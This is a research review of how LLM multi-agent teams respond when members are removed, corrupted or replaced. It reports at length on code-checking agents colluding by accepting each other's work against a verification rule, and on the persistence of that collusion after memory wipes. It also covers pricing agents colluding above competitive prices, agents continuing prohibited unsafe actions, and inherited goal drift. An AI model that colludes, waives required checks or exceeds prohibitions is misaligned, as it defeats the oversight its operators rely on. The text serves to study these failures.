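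Lu and colleagues calculated 80 Shapley values for removals, one for each agent in each layout. Removal lowered success in 91% of these cases, and in the remaining seven it raised success by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the Coder on LiveCodeBench did the most damage, lowering success by 0.62 in the independent layout and 0.64 in the decentralised one, because only the Coder had the tool for writing a solution. The other three agents ran on the same model and could presumably have written code, but they had no way to take over.

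Removing an agent from a full team could still help. On WorkBench, Lu and colleagues removed the agent that had looked most dispensable on a separate set of tasks. The success rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the team used 26.5% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. This is compatible with the 91%, because Shapley values also include what an agent adds to very small teams, where almost any agent is useful, while the weakest agent in a full team may only hinder the others.

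In repeat experiments with other models, removing the top-ranked agent improved success in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 points on average. Removing several agents eventually lowered success, and on BrowseComp-Plus the GPT-5.4 teams did worse from the first removal. A team that does just as well after losing a member may have been too large.

Changing an agent's model had a median effect of 0.012, compared with 0.026 for removing the agent, and 46% of the swaps helped. The difference was largest for orchestrators. Removing one lowered success by 0.16 to 0.34, while changing its model changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03.

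The earlier PlanCraft figures come from Shapley values and are less reliable than these. Those figures showed the effects of removals concentrated on a few agents and the effects of swaps spread out. Leave-one-out shows the reverse for the same centralised team, with an evenness of 0.53 for removals and 0.39 for swaps, although the original pattern holds in six of the eight combinations of benchmark and layout that have an orchestrator. Evenness also ignores the size of the effects, so if every swap does almost nothing, random variation alone could make the effects look evenly spread.

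The result of a swap also depends on the substitute. When Lu and colleagues put the very small model Llama-3.2-3B into PlanCraft agents, it took almost no useful actions, so the swap had much the same effect as a removal.

Better instructions helped in 61% of cases, but often not for the agents whose removal did the most damage. Removing the LiveCodeBench Coder was ruinous, yet giving it better instructions produced a gain of only 0.02 to 0.03. When the researchers used removal scores to choose one agent to improve, average success across the benchmarks reached 44.2%. When they chose by the measured effect of new instructions, using leave-one-out, it reached 48.0%.

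Scoring all the combinations on PlanCraft cost about $7 per layout with a judge, compared with $264 with real removals. But the judges made frequent errors there, and neither self-criticism nor a vote over three attempts reliably improved them. On LiveCodeBench, they did well when agents worked alone, mostly predicting correctly that a team without the Coder would fail. When the agents could communicate, the judges rated such teams much more likely to succeed, although these teams still solved nothing.

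An agent's importance also depended on the outcome measured. In MDTeamGPT, an AI medical team, one agent assigns the patient to specialists, the specialists discuss the case, and reviewers check the result. Lu and colleagues swapped the agents' models one at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The agents' rankings on the two measures were nearly opposite. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any swap. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

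The diagnostic test had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.01 is a single question, and chance probably affected the accuracy ranking a good deal. The practical result is clearer. Swapping the models of three selected agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy, whereas removing three agents reduced it by 4.6 points.

### Losing the orchestrator

Removing the orchestrator hurt performance more than removing any other agent in every centralised and hybrid team that Lu and colleagues tested. In this software, the orchestrator divides up the task, decides when to stop and writes the final answer. If nothing else in the program can submit an answer, the team fails without the orchestrator however well the workers do, so the result does not necessarily show that these teams depend on leadership. Lu and colleagues set the score to zero by definition for some configurations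 with no worker or orchestrator left, and they warn that this convention can confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

*AutoData* (2025) describes a team of agents that collects data from the web. The researchers kept the manager and two other agents in all their removal experiments, because removing certain agents would have left them with code that did not work.

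In a centralised team, all messages pass through the orchestrator, so removing it also cuts the workers off from each other. The decentralised layout better shows what workers can do without a leader. It has the same workers and no orchestrator, but the software lets them share findings and stop when enough of them agree. On BrowseComp-Plus, the three layouts with communication each solved between 42% and 49% of the questions, with or without an orchestrator, while agents working alone solved 4%. The workers needed each other's findings, but could manage without a leader when the software was designed for it.

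A fairer test is to replace the orchestrator with something simpler, so that the program still runs. *Magentic-One* (2024) reports such a test on a general-purpose team whose orchestrator keeps a written plan, tracks progress and gives explicit instructions. The replacement only chose which agent should speak next. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, performance fell by 31%. Removing an ordinary worker lowered it by 21% to 39%, so planning was about as important as reading files or browsing the web.

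Research on human teams may explain such differences. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) applies this research to AI agents. According to the paper, a leader adds value only by supplying something the team would otherwise lack, and capable members with clear tasks may not need one. To test this by removing the leader, an experimenter would first have to let the workers assign tasks and submit answers themselves. Otherwise the software would prevent them from taking over the leader's role.

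Agents sometimes end up with a leader that no one appointed. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a run in which five agents shared a forum and had no assigned roles. One of them organised the others for about five hours, dividing the work, settling disputes and writing 31 of the 56 instructions addressed to a named teammate. The team's best score was 60.3 when this agent took charge, 67.9 when it last posted and 73.05 at the end of the run.

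Progress continued after the leader fell silent, but this was not a knockout experiment. The leader's plans remained on the forum for the others to follow, and progress was measured by the best score so far, which can't go down. Testing whether the team still needed the leader would require resuming the run from a saved history with and without that agent. Such leaders were also rare. Only five of the 149 runs with enough instructions to judge had one agent that gave most of the instructions throughout.

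### Faulty agents and the shape of the team

A faulty agent that stays in the system can be harder to notice than a missing one, because its errors look like ordinary work. The best-known early comparison, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. It covered two linear systems, where work passes down a chain; two flat ones, where agents talk in both directions; and two hierarchical ones, where a higher agent oversees others that talk among themselves. The researchers made one agent at a time faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages.

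On a 100-point scale, performance fell by 5.5 points on average in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The drop also varied by task. Code generation lost 22.6 points and translation lost 4.7, probably because one wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor word is still mostly right.

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer. That reasoning supports using duplicates as much as it supports hierarchy. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters in front of a judge, whereas in both linear systems it was the agent that wrote the code.

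Later work supports this reading. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in messages and found a different ranking of team structures. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of the affected runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat teams had an additional direct path for getting evidence to the agents that needed it, while the others had only one path. In *ResMAS* (2026), resilience generally rose with the number of agents and of links between them, although a hierarchical layout beat a centralised one with the same instructions.

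The finding that linear teams are weak has held up better than the finding that hierarchies have an advantage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. Stronger models were not always more robust.

Huang and colleagues also found that faults in an agent that hands out work did more damage than faults in one that carries it out. In a simulated software company, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. A two-agent system showed a similar gap. This fits the severe harm caused by removing an orchestrator, and here the system kept running.

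Inserted errors also sometimes improved the result. In one case, a second agent spotted the error and asked the first to correct it, and the first fixed an older bug as well. A disturbance can change a group's performance even if it removes nothing useful, which is a good reason to run a sham version of the experiment as a control.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector that corrected messages. A faulty coder had cut a three-agent chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and these measures raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. But the remedy doesn't work when agents are missing, because an inspector can't correct an answer that never arrives. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) terminated agents at random during runs, and the score of a team with both measures fell from 68.1% to 4.5% on a benchmark of building desktop-style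 applications.

Removing a faulty agent may also come too late if other agents have already adopted its behaviour. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out prohibited actions in 40–95% of cases when given records of half-finished unsafe work to continue, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks.

### Do the remaining agents take over?

Reorganising takes time, and most of these experiments allow very little. Lu and colleagues gave communicating teams at most five rounds per task. An agent's value can also appear late. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) points out that an agent which fails in one round, because of a hallucination or a gap in its knowledge, may recover and make a critical contribution later, which researchers will miss if they remove it as redundant after that round.

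The immediate loss can mislead in another way, because removing an agent changes what the other agents see. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proves that this shift can bias the removed agent's measured contribution. For instance, a programmer agent that always received a plan may do badly without one partly because the situation is unfamiliar. It might do better after several more tasks, but a single score can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of losing the plan. The bias disappears if the removed agent's messages reached no other agent. The paper calls such an agent redundant, but it differs from a backup, which would be needed if its duplicate were removed.

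When an agent is removed, the remaining agents sometimes make up for the missing ability. *Magentic-One* reports several such cases from the logs of its removal experiments. One task was expected to require running a program, but the agents that wrote and executed code had both been removed. The others solved it by having the file-reading agent read the program and work out what it would print. When the file-reading agent was removed instead, the other agents looked for an online viewer to open a PDF.

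These examples show teams compensating for a missing agent, but they are only anecdotes. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and average performance still fell with every removal. The missing agents were absent from the start, so no team had to notice a loss. The user also supplied the goal.

When another agent takes over a removed agent's role, the results can still be worse. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a system that answers questions from public datasets, removing one specialist at a time and having the orchestrator do its work. Judges compared the reports with those of the full team. Across five models, the versions without the analysis agent lost 76–100% of the comparisons, and those without the agent that finds data lost 79.5–98%.

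El Kandoussi ran group chats in which one agent returned only errors, and counted 166 "compensation events" across nine of twelve series of runs. Eight of the 13 events in the baseline series were only remarks that the agent was absent. Agents took over its task in two and shared out its work in three, so there were five actual responses in 21 runs. No events occurred when the instructions did not make agents aware of their peers, and events were most frequent when agents appeared under their models' real names. Whether a group responds to a loss seems to depend heavily on whether its members can see that an agent is missing.

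However, agents can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes teams working on interdependent tasks. When one agent fell behind, the others stalled and repeated themselves, with messages such as "Still blocked on task-5 (Dev3)." In another run, an agent announced that it was idle and asked to be told if anyone reassigned work to it. These teams had free capacity and knew where the hold-up was, but they probably lacked a rule that let one agent take another's task.

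*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the broadest claim of recovery. In groups of 32 agents, work quality recovered within one iteration after a random agent was removed, and just as fast after a "hub" agent was removed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the groups used a complete network. Every agent in such a network has the same number of links, so it is unclear what made the hub central.

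An AI judge scored the work on synthetic tasks. For the most resilient of the three coordination schemes, Dochkina reports zero variance in quality, which suggests that the score was largely insensitive to losses. In a separate experiment with 256 agents, about 45% were idle, so large groups of this kind may have many more members than they need. Dochkina reports no comparison with fresh groups of 31.

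*Waggle* (2026) ran a harder test, in which groups had to change their answer while short of members. It gave groups of 32 or 64 agents new evidence against their current answer and, at the same moment, suspended 10% of the agents for two update intervals. The groups recovered in 32 of 40 settings and kept 92.5% of the quality of an undisturbed reference run. The suspended agents came back, so the experiment did not test permanent loss.

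Lee and colleagues come closest to a proper mid-run knockout, and their results differ greatly between systems. On the application-building benchmark, randomly terminating agents cut the score of MetaGPT, a simulated software company with a fixed sequence of roles, from 70.5% to 7.4%. EvoMAC, another team of coding agents, fell only from 72.8% to 48.0%, although it had no explicit mechanism for detecting or replacing lost members. Lee and colleagues say that other agents can partly compensate for individual failures, which may explain EvoMAC's smaller drop, but they did not trace which agents did the missing work. They also ran only three trials, and EvoMAC's score varied widely between them.

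Success for the paper's own system, MA-Mesh, fell only from 75.3% to 71.1% when agents were terminated. A monitor attached to each agent detects when it stops responding, and a separate "meta-agent" then creates a new agent for the same role. Success stayed between 66% and 69% with 20% to 60% of agents terminated. Adding this monitoring and replacement layer to MetaGPT raised its score under terminations from 7.4% to 66.9%.

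The recovery clearly came from this replacement mechanism. On a web development benchmark, where Lee and colleagues combined terminations with corrupted instructions and messages, the full system scored 49.8%, but only 4.1% with the replacement step switched off. The surviving workers had not learned to cover for one another. Every recovery depended on the meta-agent, which does none of the team's ordinary work. Lee and colleagues never tested removing it, because they assumed that it and the monitors never fail.

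## Does the behaviour survive when a member is replaced?

MA-Mesh could restore a team by starting a new agent because the new agent's instructions described the job. But agents also pick up some behaviour while working together that isn't in their instructions, and a replacement with the same instructions starts without it. Whether the group regains that behaviour depends on what sustained it. Cahyono tested this most directly, using the pairs of code checkers, Alice and Bob, that come to accept each other's work against the rules.

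### The game and its saved histories

The game comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) by Shi, Zhang and Yang. According to Cahyono, they found collusion in 94% of trajectories across ten models. In each episode, both agents test a Python function against its specification, record whether it has a bug, send each other two short messages and give their verdicts. The rule requires a complete log, which never fits into the messages, so every acceptance breaks it.

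An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges its partner's work, and 10 more if its partner correctly judges the agent's work. Accepting usually earns the most, presumably because most of the work is sound. After the verdicts, each agent learns what it earned and why, and writes a private reflection. All of this stays in its memory for the next episode.

Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept. Alice collects 10 points for a correct acceptance whether or not Bob accepts Alice's work in return, so each agent has its own reason to break the rule. A firm in a price cartel, by contrast, needs its rival to raise prices too, because it loses customers if it raises its price alone. A colluding pair may therefore be no more than two agents that have each learned to break the rule.

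Shi and colleagues distinguished collusion that agents agree on in the chat from collusion that begins when one of them privately relaxes the rule. Cahyono saw explicit agreements in five of the fifteen Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs, four of the fifteen DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs and none of the fifteen GPT-6-Luna pairs.

Cahyono saved the history of each of these 45 pairs at the pair's second mutual acceptance, then resumed the histories under different changes, usually for five episodes. Every version of a history had the same tasks after resuming. Including the control pairs, there were 1,325 runs.

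### Replacement without the reward

The pairs needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. For each model, fifteen pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of ten episodes. When Cahyono silently stopped the reward for pairs that were already colluding, GPT-6-Luna pairs went on accepting each other's work in 78% of episodes, compared with 83% when the reward continued. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs did so in 100% of episodes in both conditions.

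Telling the agents that rewards had ended left the rates at 56%, 100% and 97%. While the reward continued, an unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance had no clear effect either. When a message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate dropped to 19%, but DeepSeek's and Gemini's were still 82% and 86%.

Replacing one member by wiping its memory had a much larger effect. With the reward off, the newcomers rejected their partner's work in all 294 of their verdicts, so all three models scored 0 on the recovery index.

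The old partners accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of verdicts. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often than they had beside their former partners, when their rates were 88% and 100%. So a partner that kept to the rule weakened the habit in these two models.

Telling the old partner about the replacement made no difference. In a separate arm, Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna's old partners that Bob (or Alice) was now a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. They accepted in 73% of verdicts, the same as when they weren't told, and none of their 146 reasons mentioned the change. If they had been keeping up their side of a deal, they would presumably have cared that the other party was gone.

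### Replacement with the reward on

While the reward was active, a newcomer could learn to accept work in the same way as its predecessor. Cahyono counted collusion as re-formed if the pair accepted each other's work twice within five episodes.

| With the reward on | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Collusive episodes, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
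| Collusive episodes, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Recovery index | 0.32 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Collusion formed again, one replaced | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Collusion formed again, both replaced | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

GPT-6-Luna has 30 runs in one row because Cahyono replaced Alice in one version of each history and Bob in another. Its index is (33 − 12) / (78 − 12) = 0.32, so pairs with one original member kept about a third of the advantage that intact pairs had over fresh ones. Gemini's pairs kept about two fifths. No pair colluded in the first episode after the replacement, which the averages don't show. Collusion then formed again, sooner than it did between two newcomers.

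The test could not have detected persistence in DeepSeek, so its index of 0 does not show that the behaviour disappeared. The newcomer always rejected in its first episode, which capped the pair at four collusive episodes out of five, or 80%. DeepSeek pairs with one newcomer reached 79%, and so did pairs with two. Fresh DeepSeek agents learn to accept so fast that an experienced partner could not speed them up. The experienced agents still accepted in 99% of verdicts, so they had kept their habit.

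In the other two models, an old partner could speed up the return to collusion in two ways. It might persuade the newcomer to accept, or it might already be accepting, so that the pair colluded as soon as the newcomer learned from the reward to accept. The newcomers' acceptance rates help to separate these explanations. Gemini newcomers accepted 49% of the time beside an old partner, compared with 22% for agents in pairs where both were new, so the old partner seems to have influenced them. For GPT-6-Luna the figures were 40% and 31%, and the difference was not consistent across histories. Much of GPT-6-Luna's index of 0.32 could therefore come from the old agent keeping its habit while the newcomer learned from scratch.

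Cahyono also replaced the removed agent with one running a different model, testing all six combinations of the three models. Collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 between two fresh agents with the same mix of models. The difference was in the same direction in every combination, but the speed-up was statistically clear in only two, both pairing DeepSeek with Gemini.

| Old partner | Newcomer | Formed again, one replaced | Formed, both fresh |
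|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

How often a newcomer accepted depended largely on its own model. DeepSeek newcomers accepted in 75% to 79% of their verdicts whichever model they joined. This was close to their rate among fresh agents, so an old partner added little to what they were already learning from the reward. An old partner had more influence on a Gemini newcomer, which accepted 68% of the time with an old DeepSeek partner, compared with 44% in a fresh pair of the same two models.

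### Which memories matter

Besides wiping whole memories, Cahyono deleted one part of both agents' memories at a time, again with the reward off. The deleted part was the past chat, the private reflections, or the reasons the agents had written with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
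| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Verdict reasons | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exception was GPT-6-Luna without its chat. DeepSeek seems to hold the behaviour in several places, any of which is enough to sustain it. The same redundancy makes single knockouts misleading in yeast and neural networks. GPT-6-Luna shows a milder form of this redundancy. Deleting its reflections left 66% and deleting its verdict reasons left 26%, but deleting both left 3%.

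Without the chat, Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to collude still did so in 22 of 23 episodes, even though they had made the agreement in that chat. Pairs that had drifted into collusion continued in 11 of 50. Cahyono suggests that agents restate an agreement elsewhere, for example in their verdict reasons, so that a copy survives the deletion.

A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories tested whether collusion could sustain itself after the reward ended. Cahyono limited the agents' memory to their last few episodes, so that they gradually forgot the rewarded period. With a full memory, pairs colluded in 18 of the first 25 episodes after the reward ended and in 18 of the next 25. With a memory of five episodes, they colluded in 6 of the first 25 and none of the next 25. With a memory of two, they stopped immediately. A self-sustaining convention should have continued when the agents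 remembered only their recent unrewarded collusion, but these pairs apparently needed to remember being rewarded for it.

### Copying or reasoning

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so an old partner might keep accepting only because its record is full of acceptances. To test this, Cahyono cut each history off before its first mutual acceptance, when the record was mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. An agent that only copied its earlier verdicts would have kept rejecting, but 29 of 30 first verdicts by GPT-6-Luna were acceptances, as were 30 of 30 by DeepSeek and 29 of 30 by Gemini.

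This control rules out blind copying, but it could miss a weak tendency to repeat past choices. In the control, both the new rule and the reward favoured accepting, so any tendency to repeat old rejections had strong opposition. In the main experiment, once the reward stopped, the only opposition was a rule the agents were already ignoring, so a weak tendency could matter there. The control also provides the least evidence about DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average.

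Repairing the channel, which made the rule possible to follow, worked more reliably than any penalty or audit. Cahyono told agents with a record of accepting that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. So the colluders could still read a log and reject bad work, and they did so from the first episode after the repair.

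Their breach was also narrow. In another GPT-6-Luna pilot, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said "no". None of the colluders' 60 answers was a lie, although the same agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes. When Bob admitted that an answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it anyway, Alice accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. With the channel fully closed, colluders accepted work 4 times in 60. They had come to treat a summary as good enough evidence, rather than to cover for each other.

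### Pricing algorithms and their partners

Earlier work on algorithms that set prices gave almost the opposite result. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error, keeping a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could set in each situation. Two such programs competing in a simulated market often settle on prices well above the competitive level. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched off learning and paired programs that had trained with different partners. Prices fell back, on average, to the competitive level.

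Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test with 1,024 trained pairs. They scored prices from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. Programs playing their own training partners averaged 0.669, but frozen programs matched with programs from other pairs averaged 0.134. The average was about the same, 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

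This happens because each program learns to handle only a few situations. Each program chose among 15 prices based on the two firms' previous prices, so it could face 225 situations. The programs experimented less and less as training went on, and they came to spend nearly all their time in a few situations around their usual prices. Their table entries for the other situations kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of tries. An unfamiliar program, whose table has different gaps, soon moves the original program into situations for which it has learned nothing useful.

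An LLM agent's record in Cahyono's game is more portable because it contains reasons in ordinary language. One such reason, that concrete test results in a summary are sufficient evidence, applies to any partner that sends a summary. Similarly, when Eschenbaum and colleagues let each pricing program react only to its own last price, collusion did carry over to new opponents, since the program could no longer tailor its behaviour to one rival's moves.

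However, the comparison is weakened because the games differ as well as the agents. High prices are profitable only if the rival also keeps its price high, while an agent in the checking game can profit by accepting on its own. Nobody seems to have replaced members of both LLM pairs and Q-learning pairs in the same game. The closest experiment is a mixed market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), where an LLM seller tried to establish cooperative prices and a trained Q-learning seller did not respond.

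Incentives can rebuild collusion between pricing programs too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues rematched trained programs but let them keep learning. The profit gain from collusion fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible maximum, then partly recovered over tens of thousands more periods. This resembles what happened in Cahyono's replacements with the reward on, but the recovery was much slower.

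A return to normal prices after a disturbance is also weak evidence that trained pricing programs punish each other for cheating. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program in a pair to undercut the other for a single period, the rival cut its price and then both went back to their old prices, in 98% of pairs. A forced price increase typically set off the same response, although a cartel would have no reason to punish one. This counts against economists' reading of the pattern as a cartel punishing a cheat. In 89% of pairs, every one of the 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned after any disturbance. The best available plan for cheating would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, but the programs had simply never tried it.

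Cahyono tried to extend the replacement test to LLM agents in markets, but the attempt failed. In one pilot, two GPT-6-Luna firms set prices for 30 periods, and collusion formed in three of five markets. Both firms then stayed within the collusive price range in all 30 further periods if neither was replaced, in 9 of 30 if one was, and in 1 of 30 if both were. Replacement moved prices out of that range by raising them, because new firms opened near the highest price allowed, which was above the monopoly price. The figures therefore don't show that collusion depends on the members. In the other pilot, a simulated auction, no seller could gain by undercutting the rest, so sellers had no incentive to lower prices.

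A test of persistence needs newcomers who clearly lack the behaviour, as they do in the checking game.

### Moving the memory instead of the member

If memory carries a behaviour, moving the memory should move the behaviour. Alisch and colleagues tested this in a social world of fifty agents by exchanging the memories and conversation histories of two agents while leaving their personas in place. Mary was a regular contact of one of the two, Leonard. In an unaltered copy of the world, she sent 574 messages to Leonard's account over the next 24 hours. After the exchange, she sent none to that account and 30 to the account that now held Leonard's memories.

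Mary's memory was untouched, so the relationship between the two agents partly moved with Leonard's memories to a new account. It was much weaker there, and this is a single case observed for a day. Part of the old pattern stayed with the original account because its subscription list, which was stored outside any agent's memory, still included Mary. The account's new occupant answered the posts that arrived with 272 messages to Mary.

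Experiments with single agents show that a record can shape a model that had no part in making it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to favour low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps. Newer models, all from 2025, hardly drifted when they played from the start. But when they continued from GPT-4o-mini's record for ten more steps, several kept drifting, and others identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests.

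If an operator replaces a misbehaving agent but gives its files to the successor, the successor may therefore misbehave in much the same way. Cahyono's newcomers behaved well because they received no record.

How much of the old member's behaviour passes to its replacement depends on the form of the record. Cahyono's agents kept complete transcripts, but many deployed agents work from summaries or look up selected notes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. They measured how far the new model's habits, such as the length of its search queries, moved towards those of the model it replaced. With a full transcript, many habits moved more than halfway. Using a summary instead reduced this shift substantially.

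Replacing a weak model's transcript with summaries raised a stronger successor's success rate from 23.7% to 29.9%, but summarising the strong model's transcript cut the weak successor's rate from 28.6% to 14.7%. Such summaries might also have weakened the collusion in Cahyono's pairs, depending on what they kept. A summary that recorded "accepting on the basis of test results worked well" would have preserved the part that mattered to the collusion.

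### The limits of one game

Nearly all of Cahyono's results come from one type of task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database questions, the pattern after a replacement was similar. With the reward off, old partners accepted in 25 of 50 verdicts and newcomers in none. But telling intact pairs that the reward had ended cut their collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks. Whether collusion persists after an explicit notice may therefore depend largely on the task.

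The 45 histories are also a selected group, because Cahyono kept only pairs that began colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Slower pairs might give up collusion more easily. Cahyono tested newcomers from other models only with the reward on, so it is unknown whether an old DeepSeek partner could persuade a Gemini newcomer to collude without the reward. Each run followed the pair for at most five episodes after a replacement, so a newcomer that never accepted might have done so given more time.

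### In the members or in the pair

Within those limits, the results suggest that the behaviour depends on the members' memories and the reward rather than on the pair itself. Without the reward, an old partner never got a newcomer to adopt the behaviour, although the two exchanged messages in every episode. Gemini's newcomers learned faster beside an experienced partner, but only while the reward was present.

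The pricing programs' collusion comes closer to being a behaviour of the pair, because it collapsed when either program was given a new partner. The LLM agents' behaviour survived the same change because each agent could sustain it on its own.

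## What remains when the underlying model or decision rule is changed?

Wiping an agent's memory leaves its model in place, and the model alone may be enough to bring the old behaviour back. Cahyono's newcomers clearly lacked the old habit at first, but many group behaviours are closer to a model's default behaviour. In those cases, a new copy may act just as its predecessor did without learning anything from the others, and the group will seem to have restored its habit.

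Anthropic gives examples of how alike copies of a model can be. When 30 agents running on one model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that computes realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

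If an experimenter replaces one of the 18 agents with a new copy, the copy will probably choose the same name, since 60% of the agents chose it with no shared history. Its choice therefore isn't evidence about the group. A fresh group would show that the name comes back by itself, but not whether it comes from the model or the task. Running the fresh group on a different model helps separate these two sources, though not completely, because models trained on much of the same text may share some defaults.

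Copies that make similar decisions can look coordinated, and can even match each other's prices without exchanging messages, but the similarity may also harm their performance. In one run, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same company's models.

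### Pricing agents with different partners

Prices are a convenient outcome to measure in a model swap because economic theory gives a competitive price to compare them with. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues had agents repeatedly set prices for identical products. Most agents ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Agents normally saw everyone's past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed each agent to be either patient, valuing future profits almost as much as present ones, or myopic, considering only profits in the current period.

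Two myopic agents settled on $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Two patient agents settled on $1.80, which is 22% higher and close to the $1.92 a monopolist would charge. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and prices counted as settled once they stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
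| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | Never |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest seller's price in the last period, averaged over the runs.

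The percentages for three, four and five sellers are too low, because the competitive price of $1.47 applies only to two sellers. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. The three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. The five sellers failed to agree on a price, but their prices did not fall to the competitive level.

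These results also show that sharing a model is not enough to make agents agree. The five agents were copies with the same instructions and patience, but they never reached agreement.

When Keppo and colleagues paired the usual model with a larger, 14-billion-parameter one, prices settled only slightly lower but took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed. Both models came from the same family, and DeepSeek had trained both to imitate the reasoning of the same larger system, so they may share the defaults that the swap was supposed to remove.

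A more demanding test replaced both agents with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. The gap between patient and myopic sellers remained. Two patient agents settled on $2.31, or 57% above the competitive price, and two myopic ones on $1.05, barely above the cost of $1. Neither price maximised profit, however. The patient pair would have earned more at $1.92, and either myopic agent could have earned more immediately by raising its price. GPT-5-mini seems to have exaggerated whatever its instructions suggested. Changing the model did not eliminate the patient pair's high price, but instructing the pair to avoid collusion lowered it to $1.04.

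Collusion broke down when a patient agent faced a Q-learning program. The program had first trained against another Q-learning program until its preferred price in every situation stayed the same for 100,000 periods, and was then frozen. In one run, the agent held its price at $1.59, and its stated reason was to encourage cooperation. The program charged $1.51, and the agent eventually cut its price to match.

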